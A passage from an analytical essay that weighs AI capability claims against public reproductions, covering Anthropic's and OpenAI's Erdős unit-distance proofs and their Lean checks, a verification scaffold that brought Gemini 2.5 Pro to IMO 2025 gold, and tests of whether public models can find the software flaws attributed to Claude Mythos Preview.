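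4. Build the point set much as OpenAI's proof does, by projecting part of a lattice onto the plane, and rescale the steps to length 1.
5. Compare the growth rates. The extra exponent is at least a multiple of 1/log t, while log log n is roughly proportional to g. If g is a large enough multiple of C log t, the extra exponent exceeds C/log log n.

This argument does not give a fixed gain because of the number of classes. In OpenAI's fields, that number is at most H^f for a fixed H, so the same few primes outweigh it at every degree. In Alpöge's fields, the bound on its logarithm is of order 2^g·g log g, which grows faster than the degree, so the proof needs more primes as the degree rises, and 1/log t shrinks.

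In *A digestion of unit distance constructions*, Terence Tao (2026) uses almost the same fields and attributes the approach to Mythos. He raises g as far as the argument allows, to a small multiple of t/log t, and gets n^(1+c/log log log n). He notes that using the fields from OpenAI's proof in the Mythos construction recovers the fixed gain. The table compares the extra exponents, with every unknown or unoptimised constant set to 1.

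| Result | Extra exponent | At ln ln n = 71.4 | At ln ln n = 10^6 | At ln ln n = 10^32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform-constant bound, C = 1 | 1/ln ln n | 0.014 | 0.000001 | 10^-32 |
| Anthropic's document | ln ln ln n/ln ln n | 0.060 | 0.000014 | 7 × 10^-31 |
| Tao's version of the Mythos construction | 1/ln ln ln n | 0.234 | 0.072 | 0.0136 |
| OpenAI's construction with Sawin's value | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 | 0.014 |

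With these constants, Tao's version gives a better bound than Sawin's until ln ln n reaches about 10^31. But OpenAI's result is stronger in the limit, which is what the conjecture is about.

### What Mythos reached, and with which scaffold

There is good evidence that Mythos reached the weaker result, since Anthropic published a proof and Tao credits the model with the construction from square roots. It is less clear how much of the one-page proof came from Mythos, because Reservoir credits only Alpöge. The only evidence that Mythos reached the fixed gain is a report in The Decoder, which writes that Mythos often took a different route from OpenAI's model but reportedly found OpenAI's solution as well. "Often" implies several runs, but The Decoder does not say how many there were or how many ended in each proof.

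Daniel Litt, who had checked OpenAI's proof, called Anthropic's result "a bit worse". Understanding AI quotes his earlier reaction to OpenAI's result, which he described as the first autonomous AI result he found exciting in itself. Tao considers the Mythos construction a reasonably natural modification of Erdős's grid. He can imagine people or AI systems finding it first, then refining it into OpenAI's construction once they saw that better fields would help.

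To run Mythos, Anthropic's team used a scaffold it had built after an AI system solved another Erdős problem, number 1196. Several instances of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, each develop approaches to the problem in isolation. One instance summarises the approaches and passes the summary to further instances, which continue independently.

OpenAI, by contrast, said that its model worked without such a scaffold. Its claim is therefore about a model alone, while Anthropic's is about a model together with a scaffold that makes many attempts and pools their ideas. If a single instance has a 5% chance of finding the key idea, the chance that at least one of twenty instances finds it is 64%, and later instances can build on the idea if the summary keeps it. The whole system can therefore succeed even if Mythos rarely succeeds in a single attempt, whereas OpenAI's success rate of about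 one half is for single attempts with the most computing. But one long attempt can also work through many ideas in turn, as OpenAI's model did, so the two companies may have used more similar amounts of computing than the designs suggest.

The result is harder to attribute to the model here than in OpenAI's case. Anthropic's document contains neither the prompt nor the model's original answer. If Opus 4.7 prepared the document, a reader cannot tell which steps Mythos wrote and which Opus repaired.

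### What the Lean proofs certify

On 11 June 2026 the mathematician Kim Morrison produced a Lean version of Alpöge's proof in one working day, using Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Harmonic's Aristotle. The Lean theorem is the exact negation of the uniform-constant form. The proof has no gaps and rests on Lean's three standard axioms.

Morrison also set up a separate check, described in Reservoir's *erdos-unit-distance-comparator*. A short file defines unit distances and states the theorem, using only Lean's main mathematical library. A program then confirms that the long proof establishes exactly this statement. Readers who trust Lean need only judge whether the short file expresses what mathematicians mean by the theorem.

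The Lean proof settles the correctness of the weaker result, but it does not cover the argument in Anthropic's longer document or the fixed gain. It also cannot show which model produced the idea, how many attempts that took, or what hints the model was given.

Morrison posted the fixed-gain statement as a separate challenge, *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*. Its title is easy to confuse with that of the finished proof, which differs mainly by including the words "uniform-constant". The challenge was still open on 12 June, although two weeks earlier Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) had announced a Lean version of OpenAI's proof. That version ran to 33,087 lines and assumed two textbook theorems without proof. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, found errors in the company's first wording of those theorems.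 Lean could not have caught these errors because it does not check whether assumptions are true.

A complete version of OpenAI's proof followed on 26 June. Boris Alexeev of OpenAI made it with the company's new model Sol, which wrote 1.2 million lines in three weeks, according to an essay by Buzzard quoted in Tildes' *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*. Much of the work went into class field theory, which Alpöge's proof avoids.

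### Did the models already have the ability?

Douglas read the Mythos result as a sign of "serious overhang" in AI mathematics, meaning that existing models could make many discoveries that nobody has yet got from them.

The timing supports him to some extent. Anthropic is unlikely to have trained a new ability into Mythos in under a week, so the model probably had the necessary ability before OpenAI's announcement. Most of the number theory in OpenAI's proof was also old, and Alpöge's version needs less of it. Public models were useful as soon as people had the construction. *Erdős unit distance exponent* records that by 25 May online forum contributors, some using GPT-5.5 Pro, had raised the fixed gain from 0.014 to about 0.0358. The page marks the new value as unverified, though Tao quotes it as established.

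The main objection is that Anthropic's team reported its runs after the answer was public, so it had the same reasons as Ma to choose this problem and persist. The Decoder does not give the prompt or say whether the instances could search the web, so they may have known that the conjecture was false. The weaker proofs are better evidence than the stronger one that the instances did not copy OpenAI's answer, because a copy would probably have used factored primes to get a fixed gain, rather than solutions of a² + b² = 4 to get a weaker result. The report that Mythos also found OpenAI's own solution is harder to interpret, because a leaked answer would produce the same result. Even the different proofs rely on number fields of growing degree, an idea that a short summary of OpenAI's work could have supplied.

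The runs therefore support the view that Mythos could carry out such a proof once someone had pointed it at the problem. Douglas's larger claim is about discoveries that nobody has made, where no announcement shows where to look. Buzzard's essay describes a more relevant case. On 11 July a colleague told him that Sol had found a counterexample to a question in algebraic geometry that Alexander Grothendieck had posed about sixty years earlier. Buzzard, who had once spent a week on the question, asked for a Lean proof. He received one of 1,076 lines four hours later and needed less than five minutes to satisfy himself that it was right. No laboratory had announced an answer beforehand, so Sol succeeded without that hint. But Sol was newer than the models of May, and Buzzard does not say how many other open questions people had tried it on without success.

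## Olympiad gold: Gemini 2.5 Pro with a checking procedure built around it

A case from July 2025 is much better documented than the Mythos result, where outsiders know little about the prompts and attempts. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that an unreleased model had reached the gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics competition for school students. Within days, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang, a professor at UCLA, reported the same score with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was already publicly available. They ran it in a scaffold that made the model check and correct its own proofs, and they published the prompts and code.

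IMO contestants sit two exams of four and a half hours, with three problems in each. They must write full proofs, and each problem is worth 7 points. In 2025 a gold medal required 35 of the 42 points, the equivalent of five perfect solutions.

### The two announcements

OpenAI announced its result first, on Saturday 19 July. The commentary *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* collects posts in which OpenAI staff described the test. An experimental reasoning model worked from the official problem statements, within the students' time limits and without tools or internet access. It solved Problems 1 to 5 and offered no solution to Problem 6. OpenAI, not the IMO, chose three former IMO medallists to mark the proofs. They marked each one independently and then had to agree on the score. OpenAI also published the proofs.

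OpenAI disclosed its method only in outline. Its researchers credited general-purpose reinforcement learning (training that rewards good answers) and heavy computation while the model works on a problem. Noam Brown wrote that the model thinks for hours. Jerry Tworek wrote that the team did very little IMO-specific work and used "no evaluation harness". The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* reports that OpenAI did not disclose the cost per problem or the model's design, and mentions hints that several copies of the model may have worked together.

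Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced Google DeepMind's result two days later in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Their model also solved the first five problems within the time limit, and the IMO's own coordinators marked its proofs by the criteria they use for students. In Deep Think mode, Gemini explores several possible solutions in parallel and combines them. For this version, DeepMind added training on theorem-proving data, gave the model a curated collection of solutions to mathematics problems, and put general hints about IMO problems into its instructions. Luong and Lockhart do not say how much computing this took. They note that the IMO confirmed only the answers and did not examine the system or the process.

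### How the checking procedure works

Huang and Yang, in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, use one model as both solver and examiner. The procedure has six stages:

1. **First solution.** The model receives the problem with instructions that put rigour above getting the right answer. If it cannot find a complete proof, it must present only what it can prove and not guess the rest.
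2. **Self-improvement.** The model reviews its solution and rewrites it. Gemini 2.5 Pro can spend at most 32,768 tokens (words or pieces of words) on reasoning in one call, and a hard problem can use up that allowance. A second call provides a new one.
3. **Verification.** A separate call tells the model to act as an IMO examiner and to look for faults without repairing them. It sorts them into critical errors, which break the argument, and justification gaps, where the conclusion may be right but the reasoning is incomplete. After a critical error it ignores every step that depends on the error. After a gap it assumes the conclusion and reads on.
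4. **Review of the error report.** This optional stage removes complaints that are themselves mistaken.
5. **Correction.** The model receives the report and repairs the proof. Where it disagrees with a complaint, it adds an explanation instead. The new version then goes back to verification.
6. **Accepting or giving up.** The procedure accepts a solution that passes verification five times in a row, and rejects one in which critical errors or major gaps persist. It can then start again from nothing, and several runs can proceed at once.

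An accepted solution takes at least seven calls to the model: one to write it, one to improve it and five to check it. Each failed check adds two more calls, one for the check and one for the correction, and resets the count of consecutive passes to zero. If a solution fails ten checks and loses six earlier passes to these resets, it takes 33 calls, not counting any reviews of the error reports. If each call uses its full token allowance, that is about 1.1 million tokens of reasoning. *IMO 2025 Problem Solver* (Yang and Huang, 2025), the guide to the published code, recommends 10 to 20 runs for harder problems, and the program starts ten by default. Ten runs of 33 calls would use up to 10.8 million tokens on one problem.

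The procedure uses five checks because a single check can miss an error. Huang and Yang found that the verifier rarely overlooks a critical error, and that repeated checks will probably catch one it has overlooked. If each check independently had a one-in-five chance of missing a given error, all five would miss it once in 3,125 cases. However, the checks are not fully independent, because the same model writes and checks the proof. An error the model doesn't recognise could pass every time.

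### The hints in the July version

The first two versions of the paper, titled *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, covered only that model and claimed that it had solved five problems. However, Huang and Yang had told the model to try induction on Problem 1 and coordinate geometry on Problem 2. It had solved only Problems 3, 4 and 5 without hints. Those three are worth 21 points, just above the 19 needed for a bronze medal.

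Huang and Yang consider these hints general, saying that they reduce the amount of searching but give no insight into the particular problem. This is doubtful for Problem 1, which concerns n lines that together cover a triangular array of points. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) explains that the key observation for a human solver is that, when n is at least 4, one line must run along a side of the triangle. Removing that line leaves the same problem with one line fewer, so it is enough to examine n = 3. That argument is an induction, so the hint named the main method of the standard solution.

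In the third version of the paper, Huang and Yang removed the caveat by deleting the hints from the prompts. They left the code unchanged and obtained proofs of both problems, though this took more computation. The fourth version added xAI's Grok-4 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and each of the three models solved Problems 1 to 5 without hints. As Huang and Yang had argued, the hints saved computation but were not essential. With a fixed number of attempts, though, that saving can determine whether the model succeeds.

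People may also have helped at first by reviewing the error report. In the July account, a person apparently did this review, and discarding mistaken complaints takes mathematical judgement. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* reproduces a reply, apparently from Huang and Yang, which promises "an automatic agent soon" and adds that a non-mathematician would find it hard to get the same score. The code came out on 24 July.

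Contamination is unlikely for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4, since both models came out before the competition and the procedure used no web search. It is harder to rule out for GPT-5, which OpenAI released afterwards.

### What the gap from the baseline measures

For comparison, Huang and Yang quote the same models' scores without the procedure. GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok-4 21.4%. These figures come from *MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025), which tests models on new competitions soon after they take place.

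The baselines already include a good deal of help. Each model wrote 32 solutions to a problem, then judged them against each other in a knockout tournament, and only the winner went to the human graders. The MathArena team did this four times for each problem and averaged the marks. One grader looked at some of the raw solutions and estimated that scores would have fallen below 10% without the selection. (Balunovic and colleagues give Grok 4 only 5.0 points, or 11.9%, instead of the 21.4% that Huang and Yang quote. The reason for the difference is unclear.)

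The table compares Gemini 2.5 Pro's baseline with its results using the procedure. Epoch AI reported the difficulty ratings, which are by Evan Chen, a coach of the US team.

| Problem | Difficulty rating | Baseline, out of 7 | Hint in the July version | With the procedure, no hints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1.0 | Induction | Solved |
| 2 | 20 | 0.0 | Analytic geometry | Solved |
| 3 | 25 | 5.0 | None | Solved |
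| 4 | 15 | 3.3 | None | Solved |
| 5 | 15 | 4.0 | None | Solved |
| 6 | 50 | 0.0 | None reported | Not solved |

If all five proofs deserve full marks, the procedure raised the score from 13.3 to 35 points. Most of that gain, 13 of 21.7 points, came on Problems 1 and 2, the two problems where Huang and Yang had at first used hints.

It is tempting to credit the whole gain to checking and correcting, but the two set-ups differ in other ways.

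The two groups used different prompts, so some of Grok 4's gain may come from clearer instructions. Balunovic and colleagues found that many of the model's first answers were extremely short and often gave only a final answer. Such an answer earns few points in a proof competition, even if the model could have written the proof. Huang and Yang require a justification for every step in their first prompt.

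The results are also scored differently, since MathArena's figure is an average over four attempts, while Huang and Yang report whether a model produced a correct proof at all. Epoch AI notes that Gemini 2.5 Pro had already solved Problem 3 in MathArena's test, so counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded would have raised the baseline too.

The procedure and the baseline also use different amounts of computing, and the procedure does not always use more. The baseline generates 32 solutions and chooses one through a knockout of 31 comparisons. At one call per comparison, that makes 63 calls for each answer it submits, while a successful run of the procedure can take as few as seven. Extra computing might explain much of the gain if the successes took twenty long runs, but it can hardly explain the gain if they came within the first few. The prompts and code are public, but the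 guide by Yang and Huang describes the published logs as examples of successful runs. Without a count of failed runs, the success rate per attempt is unknown here too.

To isolate the effect of checking, someone would have to give both methods the same number of calls and the same first prompt, and have the same people mark every answer without knowing which method produced it.

### Who marked the proofs

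The IMO did not mark Huang and Yang's proofs. In a reply reproduced in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Huang and Yang say they spent some time checking the solutions carefully. Their code guide attributes the successes to "internal runs", and Epoch AI wrote on 7 August that nobody had independently verified the result. The model's own verifier had accepted the proofs, but it is part of the method under test, so its acceptance does not count as outside marking.

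Strict marking matters because five perfect solutions, with nothing from Problem 6, give exactly 35 points, the minimum for gold. Losing one point for a small gap in a proof would turn gold into silver. Researchers who hope to show a gold-medal score are not ideal judges of whether a gap is small. In MathArena's test, two graders independently marked each anonymised solution and had to justify their marks.

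The later paper also has a small inconsistency. Huang and Yang give the accuracy as about 85.7%, but five of six problems is 83.3%, as is 35 of 42 points. One point for Problem 6 would make it 85.7%, though they count that problem as a failure.

The proofs may still be correct. Huang and Yang published them in full, so any mathematician can look for a mistake, whereas outsiders cannot check OpenAI's statement that its model used no tools. Huang and Yang also report a better test of the method. The MathArena team ran the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code came out. The model scored 94.5% with the procedure, which would have ranked 3rd among the 434 human contestants, and 57.7% without it, which would have ranked 92nd.

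That test had outside examiners, new problems and a procedure fixed in advance. It is the strongest evidence that the scaffold helps and that most of the proofs it accepts are sound. It doesn't show that the five IMO proofs are correct, because it used university problems, which depend more on knowledge and may suit a language model better.

### What it implies about the withheld models

If the proofs are sound, a public model could reach the gold-medal score in the summer of 2025, and anyone who took the two announcements to mean that no available system could do so was wrong. A commenter on *GDM also claims IMO gold medal* (Halberstadt, 2025) rightly qualified the claim, writing that Gemini 2.5 Pro could do it "with good enough scaffolding and prompt engineering".

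Huang and Yang ran neither OpenAI's nor DeepMind's model, so their result doesn't show that either one needed similar help. By DeepMind's account, its system had help from general hints, a collection of solutions and several lines of thought in parallel. OpenAI said that it used no harness. But a model that reasons for hours can draft a proof, find the mistake and start again within a single answer, which is much of what Huang and Yang's program makes Gemini do in separate calls. Only OpenAI has the records that could show whether its model did this.

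In a post quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, the mathematician Terence Tao explained why results of this kind are hard to compare. He wrote that a human team unable to reach bronze consistently under the normal olympiad rules might reach gold reliably if the students had several days for each problem, worked together, got hints from their leader, or handed in only the best of six solutions. MathArena's baselines closely resemble such a team, since even GPT-5's 16 points were below the bronze threshold. Tao's warning applies to the laboratories as much as to Huang and Yang, and he declined to comment on any self-reported result whose method had not been public before the competition.

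Huang and Yang also did not reproduce everything in OpenAI's claim. Alexander Wei, who led OpenAI's work, said that its model "knew" it had no correct solution to Problem 6. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a supposed proof that the answer was 4048, the obvious but wrong first guess. The proof depended on every tile lying wholly to one side of certain uncovered squares, but a tile can extend across both sides. This difference would matter to someone using an AI system for research, because a wrong proof wastes a mathematician's time.

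Epoch AI also considers reliability the laboratories' main achievement. Their models had one submission per problem and produced five proofs with no logical gaps, in a form that no program could check automatically. Epoch AI thinks the problems themselves required no abilities that existing models had not already shown. To match that reliability, Huang and Yang's procedure would have to submit the first proof it accepts for each problem and be right every time. The university competition results suggest that it would often be right, but the logs of successful IMO runs cannot show how often.

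Equal scores do not imply equal ability either. Five of the 2025 problems had difficulty ratings of 25 or below, and the sixth was rated 50. A system that solves those five but not the sixth gets 35 points, whether it barely solves Problem 3 or narrowly fails to solve Problem 6. The three public models also tied once they had the scaffold, although their baseline scores were far apart. By 2026, LLM Stats' *IMO 2025* listed another model, MiniMax M3, at 35 points on the same problems, as marked by AI judges. *Perfect score on IPhO 2025 theory by Gemini agent* (2026) reported full marks on the theory problems of the 2025 physics olympiad.

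### A scaffold that any user can build

Whether a score reached with a scaffold should be credited to the model depends on the claim. When the question is what people can do with public AI, the scaffolded score counts, because anyone with access to the model can build a scaffold. Huang and Yang's prompts contain general rules for writing and checking proofs, with no solutions to IMO problems. Their code is free to copy and needs only a standard programming language and paid access to a model. A company worried about misuse, or a mathematician choosing a tool, would be mistaken to judge Gemini 2.5 Pro by its baseline score.

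The skill needed also fell quickly. In July, two researchers had to design the procedure and perhaps review the error reports by hand. Once they released the code, another user could start ten runs with one command. That user would still have to pay for the runs and judge the result, and judging it is difficult for someone who cannot read an olympiad proof.

Comparing the models themselves requires using the same scaffold for both. OpenAI said that its model scored 35 points without a scaffold, and a public model that needs one has not matched that. A laboratory can also put its withheld model in a scaffold, and the combination might solve problems that neither system solves now. But a scaffold adds little if the model already does the same checking internally.

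Huang and Yang wanted to try their procedure on three stronger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think, Grok-4 Heavy and GPT-5 Pro, but none had an interface their program could use, and users could not switch off web search. Epoch AI points out that the Deep Think version Google later offered to the public was not the one that won gold. To measure the withheld models' advantage, someone would need to run them and Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same scaffold, on problems harder than Problem 3 and easier than Problem 6.

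## Software flaws found by Claude Mythos Preview: small models given the relevant code

Huang and Yang gave public models the same olympiad problems that the laboratories' models had solved, but the best-known reproduction in software security gave public models a much easier task than the original. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. It gave only selected organisations access to the model, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Within two days the security company AISLE reported that small public models could recognise two of the flaws. AISLE had shown the models only the function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) that contained each flaw.

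### Search, recognition and exploitation

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a program do something it should not. An exploit is a working method of doing so. Getting from a large program to a working exploit takes three stages:

- Search means choosing which parts of the program to examine, out of what may be millions of lines.
- Recognition means seeing that a given piece of code has a flaw and explaining why, without raising alarms over sound code.
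- Exploitation means turning the flaw into an attack that works on the real program.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a fairly simple scaffold. Claude first ranked a program's files from 1 to 5 by how likely they were to contain interesting flaws. The team then started many runs, each on a different file, beginning with the most promising. A one-paragraph prompt asked Mythos to find a vulnerability, and it could read the code, run the program and test its suspicions. Another Mythos run then judged whether each reported flaw was real and important. Professional reviewers checked the most serious reports before Anthropic sent them to the software's maintainers.

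Outsiders could check very little of this in April, because maintainers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the flaws and Anthropic was keeping the rest secret until they were repaired. For some of the secret flaws, Anthropic published a cryptographic fingerprint of its report, which will later let outsiders confirm that Anthropic had the report in April, but not that the report is right. The reproductions therefore concentrate on a few repaired flaws, mainly two in operating systems. A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD let an attacker crash a machine over the network, and a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD let an attacker take full control of certain file servers. Carlini and colleagues call the OpenBSD flaw "quite subtle" and the FreeBSD flaw relatively straightforward.

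Carlini and colleagues also compared Mythos with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, and found the largest gap in exploitation. Starting from flaws in the Firefox browser, Opus 4.6 produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos produced 181. The target was a test version of the browser without some of its usual defences. But they describe Opus 4.6 as extremely competent at finding flaws, and advise companies without access to Mythos to start searching with public models. If a public model recognises one of the flaws Anthropic reported, that is therefore consistent with what they wrote, though it contradicts a common reading of the announcement, that only Mythos could have seen these flaws.

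### The price of the OpenBSD search

Anthropic ran its scaffold on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total. The runs found the 27-year-old flaw and several dozen others. The run that found the 27-year-old flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warn that this figure "only makes sense with full hindsight".

Before the search, nobody knew which run would succeed. A budget of $50 would have covered two or three average runs. If only one run in the thousand was going to find the flaw, three runs chosen at random would have had a 0.3% chance of including it. Finding the flaw meant paying for the failed runs too, so $50 is the price of repeating the successful run once someone has identified it. But $20,000 is too high a price for this one flaw, because that money also paid for the other findings.

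An outsider who already knows which file or function contains the flaw can skip almost all of this expense. Comparing the price of one request to a small model with Anthropic's $20,000 is therefore misleading, because Anthropic spent most of that money searching for flaws, while the small model only has to recognize a flaw in the code it is given.

### AISLE's test with isolated functions

*AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, by AISLE's founder and chief scientist Stanislav Fort, reports the company's test. Fort sent each function to eight models in a single request. The models could not run code, open other files or search the web. Several dated from 2025, before the flaws became public, so contamination is unlikely.

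All eight models recognised the FreeBSD flaw. The smallest, GPT-OSS-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters for each piece of text and cost $0.11 per million tokens. The flaw is a well-known type in which a program copies data into a space that may be too small for it. The request also included a hint that the data came from the network and that the sender controlled its length.

Results were mixed on the OpenBSD flaw, which arises only when several unusual conditions coincide. Fort graded the answers from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw and proposed essentially the repair that OpenBSD had made. Kimi K2 explained part of it and got an A−. The other six got B+ or lower. Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, declared the OpenBSD code safe. The hint was even stronger here, because the request told the models to consider how the code compares certain numbers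 when they wrap around to zero, a comparison central to the flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a penetration tester (someone paid to test systems by breaking into them), quotes the request.

Fort also asked the models how to exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Their answers were plausible, but none contained Mythos's solution to the hardest part, and Fort did not try any of them on a real system.

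He is open about most of these limits. He writes that the scores are an upper bound on what the models would achieve in an autonomous search, that he did not test them with tools, and that Mythos is almost certainly very capable. He argues that a well-designed scaffold would pick out the relevant code anyway, so the value lies in the system around the model and the security expertise built into it. AISLE sells such a system. The security expert Bruce Schneier cited AISLE's work as a reason to doubt that Mythos was unique, and he advises the company, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* states that AISLE "was able to replicate many of Anthropic's published anecdotes". That is true of recognizing the flaws, but AISLE's test did not include searching for them or producing a working exploit.

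### Repaired code and the cost of false alarms

Fort's argument about scaffolds is incomplete, because a scaffold that shows a model one function at a time will also show it every sound function, and the model must not report flaws in those. Soon after Fort published, Chase Brower pointed out on X that GPT-OSS-20b still reported a vulnerability when he gave it the repaired FreeBSD function.

Fort then gave both versions of the function to six models, three times each, and added the results to his article on 9 April.

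| Model | Flaw found in the original code | False alarm on the repaired code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 18 of 18 | 12 of 18 |

The six models therefore raised 12 false alarms in 18 runs. A seventh model, Gemma 4 31B, saw the repaired code once and also raised a false alarm, which brings the total to 13 in 19. GPT-OSS-20b, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek R1 reported a flaw every time, whichever version they saw, so a user could not have learned from their verdicts whether this function was flawed. Only GPT-OSS-120b told the two versions apart in every run. Three runs without a false alarm are weak evidence of reliability, though, because a model that raises false alarms half the time has a one in eight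 chance of the same result.

In a search, false alarms can far outnumber real flaws. Suppose a program has 1,000 functions and one of them has a flaw. A model that raises a false alarm on two-thirds of sound functions will flag 999 × 12/18 = 666 of them. Even if it also flags the real flaw, only one of its 667 alarms will be genuine. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each alarm will need about 111 hours.

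This example is probably too pessimistic, because it assumes that every sound function in the program has the same false-alarm rate as one repaired function, averaged over six models. The repaired function still handles untrusted data and differs from the flawed one by a single check, so it looks more suspicious than most code. The request may also have encouraged the models to find something. But because flaws are rare, even a much lower rate of 1% would give the reviewer about ten false alarms for the one real flaw.

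Neither Fort nor Carlini and colleagues report how Mythos answers when it sees the repaired function, so the table cannot show how much better Mythos is at this task. Part of Anthropic's protection against false alarms came from the scaffold, which let Mythos run the program while a standard tool reported memory errors as they occurred. Carlini and colleagues say that with this tool they had not yet encountered a false positive in the video software FFmpeg. A public model could use the same tool.

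### Whole files

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) tests how much AISLE had helped models by isolating the relevant code. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning software, gave five models (Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus) the whole file containing each flaw and a plain request to find the vulnerability. Each model had eight runs per flaw, and none of the 80 runs produced a complete and correct finding.

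Some runs came close to finding the flaws. On the FreeBSD file, GPT-5.4 named the right function and part of the mechanism in two of its eight runs. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven, but only after reporting something else. On the OpenBSD file, Opus 4.6 missed the flaw in all eight runs, while Qwen 3.6-plus mentioned the right function every time. In one run, Qwen 3.6-plus made that function its main finding and identified two of the flaw's three components.

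Semgrep then gave the models only the relevant function, as AISLE had, but without AISLE's hints. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 now identified the FreeBSD flaw and part of its mechanism in all eight runs. On the OpenBSD function, Opus 4.6 explained the flaw completely in one run and got two of its three components in the other seven, while Gemini missed the flaw every time. Semgrep still marked no FreeBSD answer as complete, because a complete answer had to include the size of the overflow. Fort's models could count as successful without meeting the same standard, so the two tests' results differ partly because of how they were marked.

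Anthropic's thousand runs cannot be compared directly with these eight, because Anthropic spread its runs over many files and Carlini and colleagues do not say how many examined the file with the OpenBSD flaw. If only a handful did, Mythos succeeded far more often on that file than the public models in Semgrep's test. Some of that difference may come from the scaffold, which let Mythos run and test the code as it worked.

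In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) ran a more tightly controlled test with six flaws that Anthropic had attributed to Mythos or that David and Gervais could link to it with high confidence. Each model received the right file, tools for reading the code and a general instruction about which kinds of errors to look for. It had no internet access and no description of the flaw. David and Gervais ran each model three times on each flaw and judged the answers by hand. GPT-5.5 found the intended flaw in 5 of 18 runs, a Claude model in 1 of 18 and Kimi K2 in none. All nine runs on the OpenBSD flaw failed. The usual mistake was to settle early on another plausible flaw in the same file.

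David and Gervais call the Claude model Opus 4.7, but the identifier they list, claude-opus-4-20250514, belongs to Claude Opus 4, which is about a year older. If the identifier is right, the single success in 18 runs is not evidence about Opus 4.7. The Kimi K2 result is more useful. Kimi K2 recognised the FreeBSD flaw in all three of Fort's repeated runs with the isolated function, but in none of David and Gervais's three runs with the files. The two tests differ in other ways too, but this is what one would expect if a model can recognise a flaw and still fail to find it among the other code in a file.

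### Scaffolds that search with public models

Public models did better when someone built a search procedure around them. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reported AISLE's test and a second reproduction, by the company Vidoc Security. According to Vidoc's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models*, the company used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, a freely available scaffold for programming tasks. The model first planned how to divide each file into parts. A separate run then examined each part and could look at other files to check a suspected flaw. The file with the FreeBSD flaw had 42 parts.

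Vidoc ran this three times for each model and case. Both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in Botan, a cryptography library, in all three runs. Opus 4.6 found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, and GPT-5.4 found it in none. Both models only partly identified the flaws in FFmpeg and wolfSSL, another cryptography library. In the closest wolfSSL run, the model identified a missing check in the right place but wrongly explained its purpose. Vidoc did not try to reproduce Anthropic's exploit.

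This is better evidence about search than AISLE's first test, because the model itself divided the file and every part got the same attention. But Vidoc chose the file knowing that it contained a flaw, and doesn't report how many false alarms came from the other 41 parts of the FreeBSD file. Scanning cost less than $30 per file. At $30, scanning the roughly 35,000 files of the FreeBSD kernel (the core of the operating system) would cost about $1 million, so a user would have to rank the files first or use a much cheaper model. Vidoc, like AISLE, sells a product for finding flaws, and its article ends by recommending that product.

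AISLE tried the cheaper model with a scanner that Fort describes in *System Over Model*. The scanner puts every file through three steps. First, a model writes a short briefing on what the file does and where untrusted data enters. In the second step, another request uses the briefing to look for flaws. In the third, the model reviews each finding several times, searching the rest of the code for evidence, before a final request accepts or rejects it. The prompts contain examples of common memory errors but don't specify which function to examine.

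Fort first tested the scanner on the file with the FreeBSD flaw. Six models found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs, and GPT-OSS-20b succeeded in two of its three. On the repaired file, the scanner raised one false alarm in 18 runs. That is a large improvement on 12 in 18, but Fort counted a run as correct even if it reported some other, imaginary flaw.

He then scanned the whole FreeBSD kernel with GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time. Hundreds of findings remained after the scanner's own review. Fort's team ranked them by confidence and examined the top 30 to 40 with the help of other AI tools. Several were real, unrepaired errors, and FreeBSD's maintainer for that part of the code confirmed at least one. Hundreds of findings in 35,000 files is a far lower rate than in the example with 666 false alarms, so repeated review evidently removes most false alarms. The project,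 including a scan of OpenBSD, cost less than $100.

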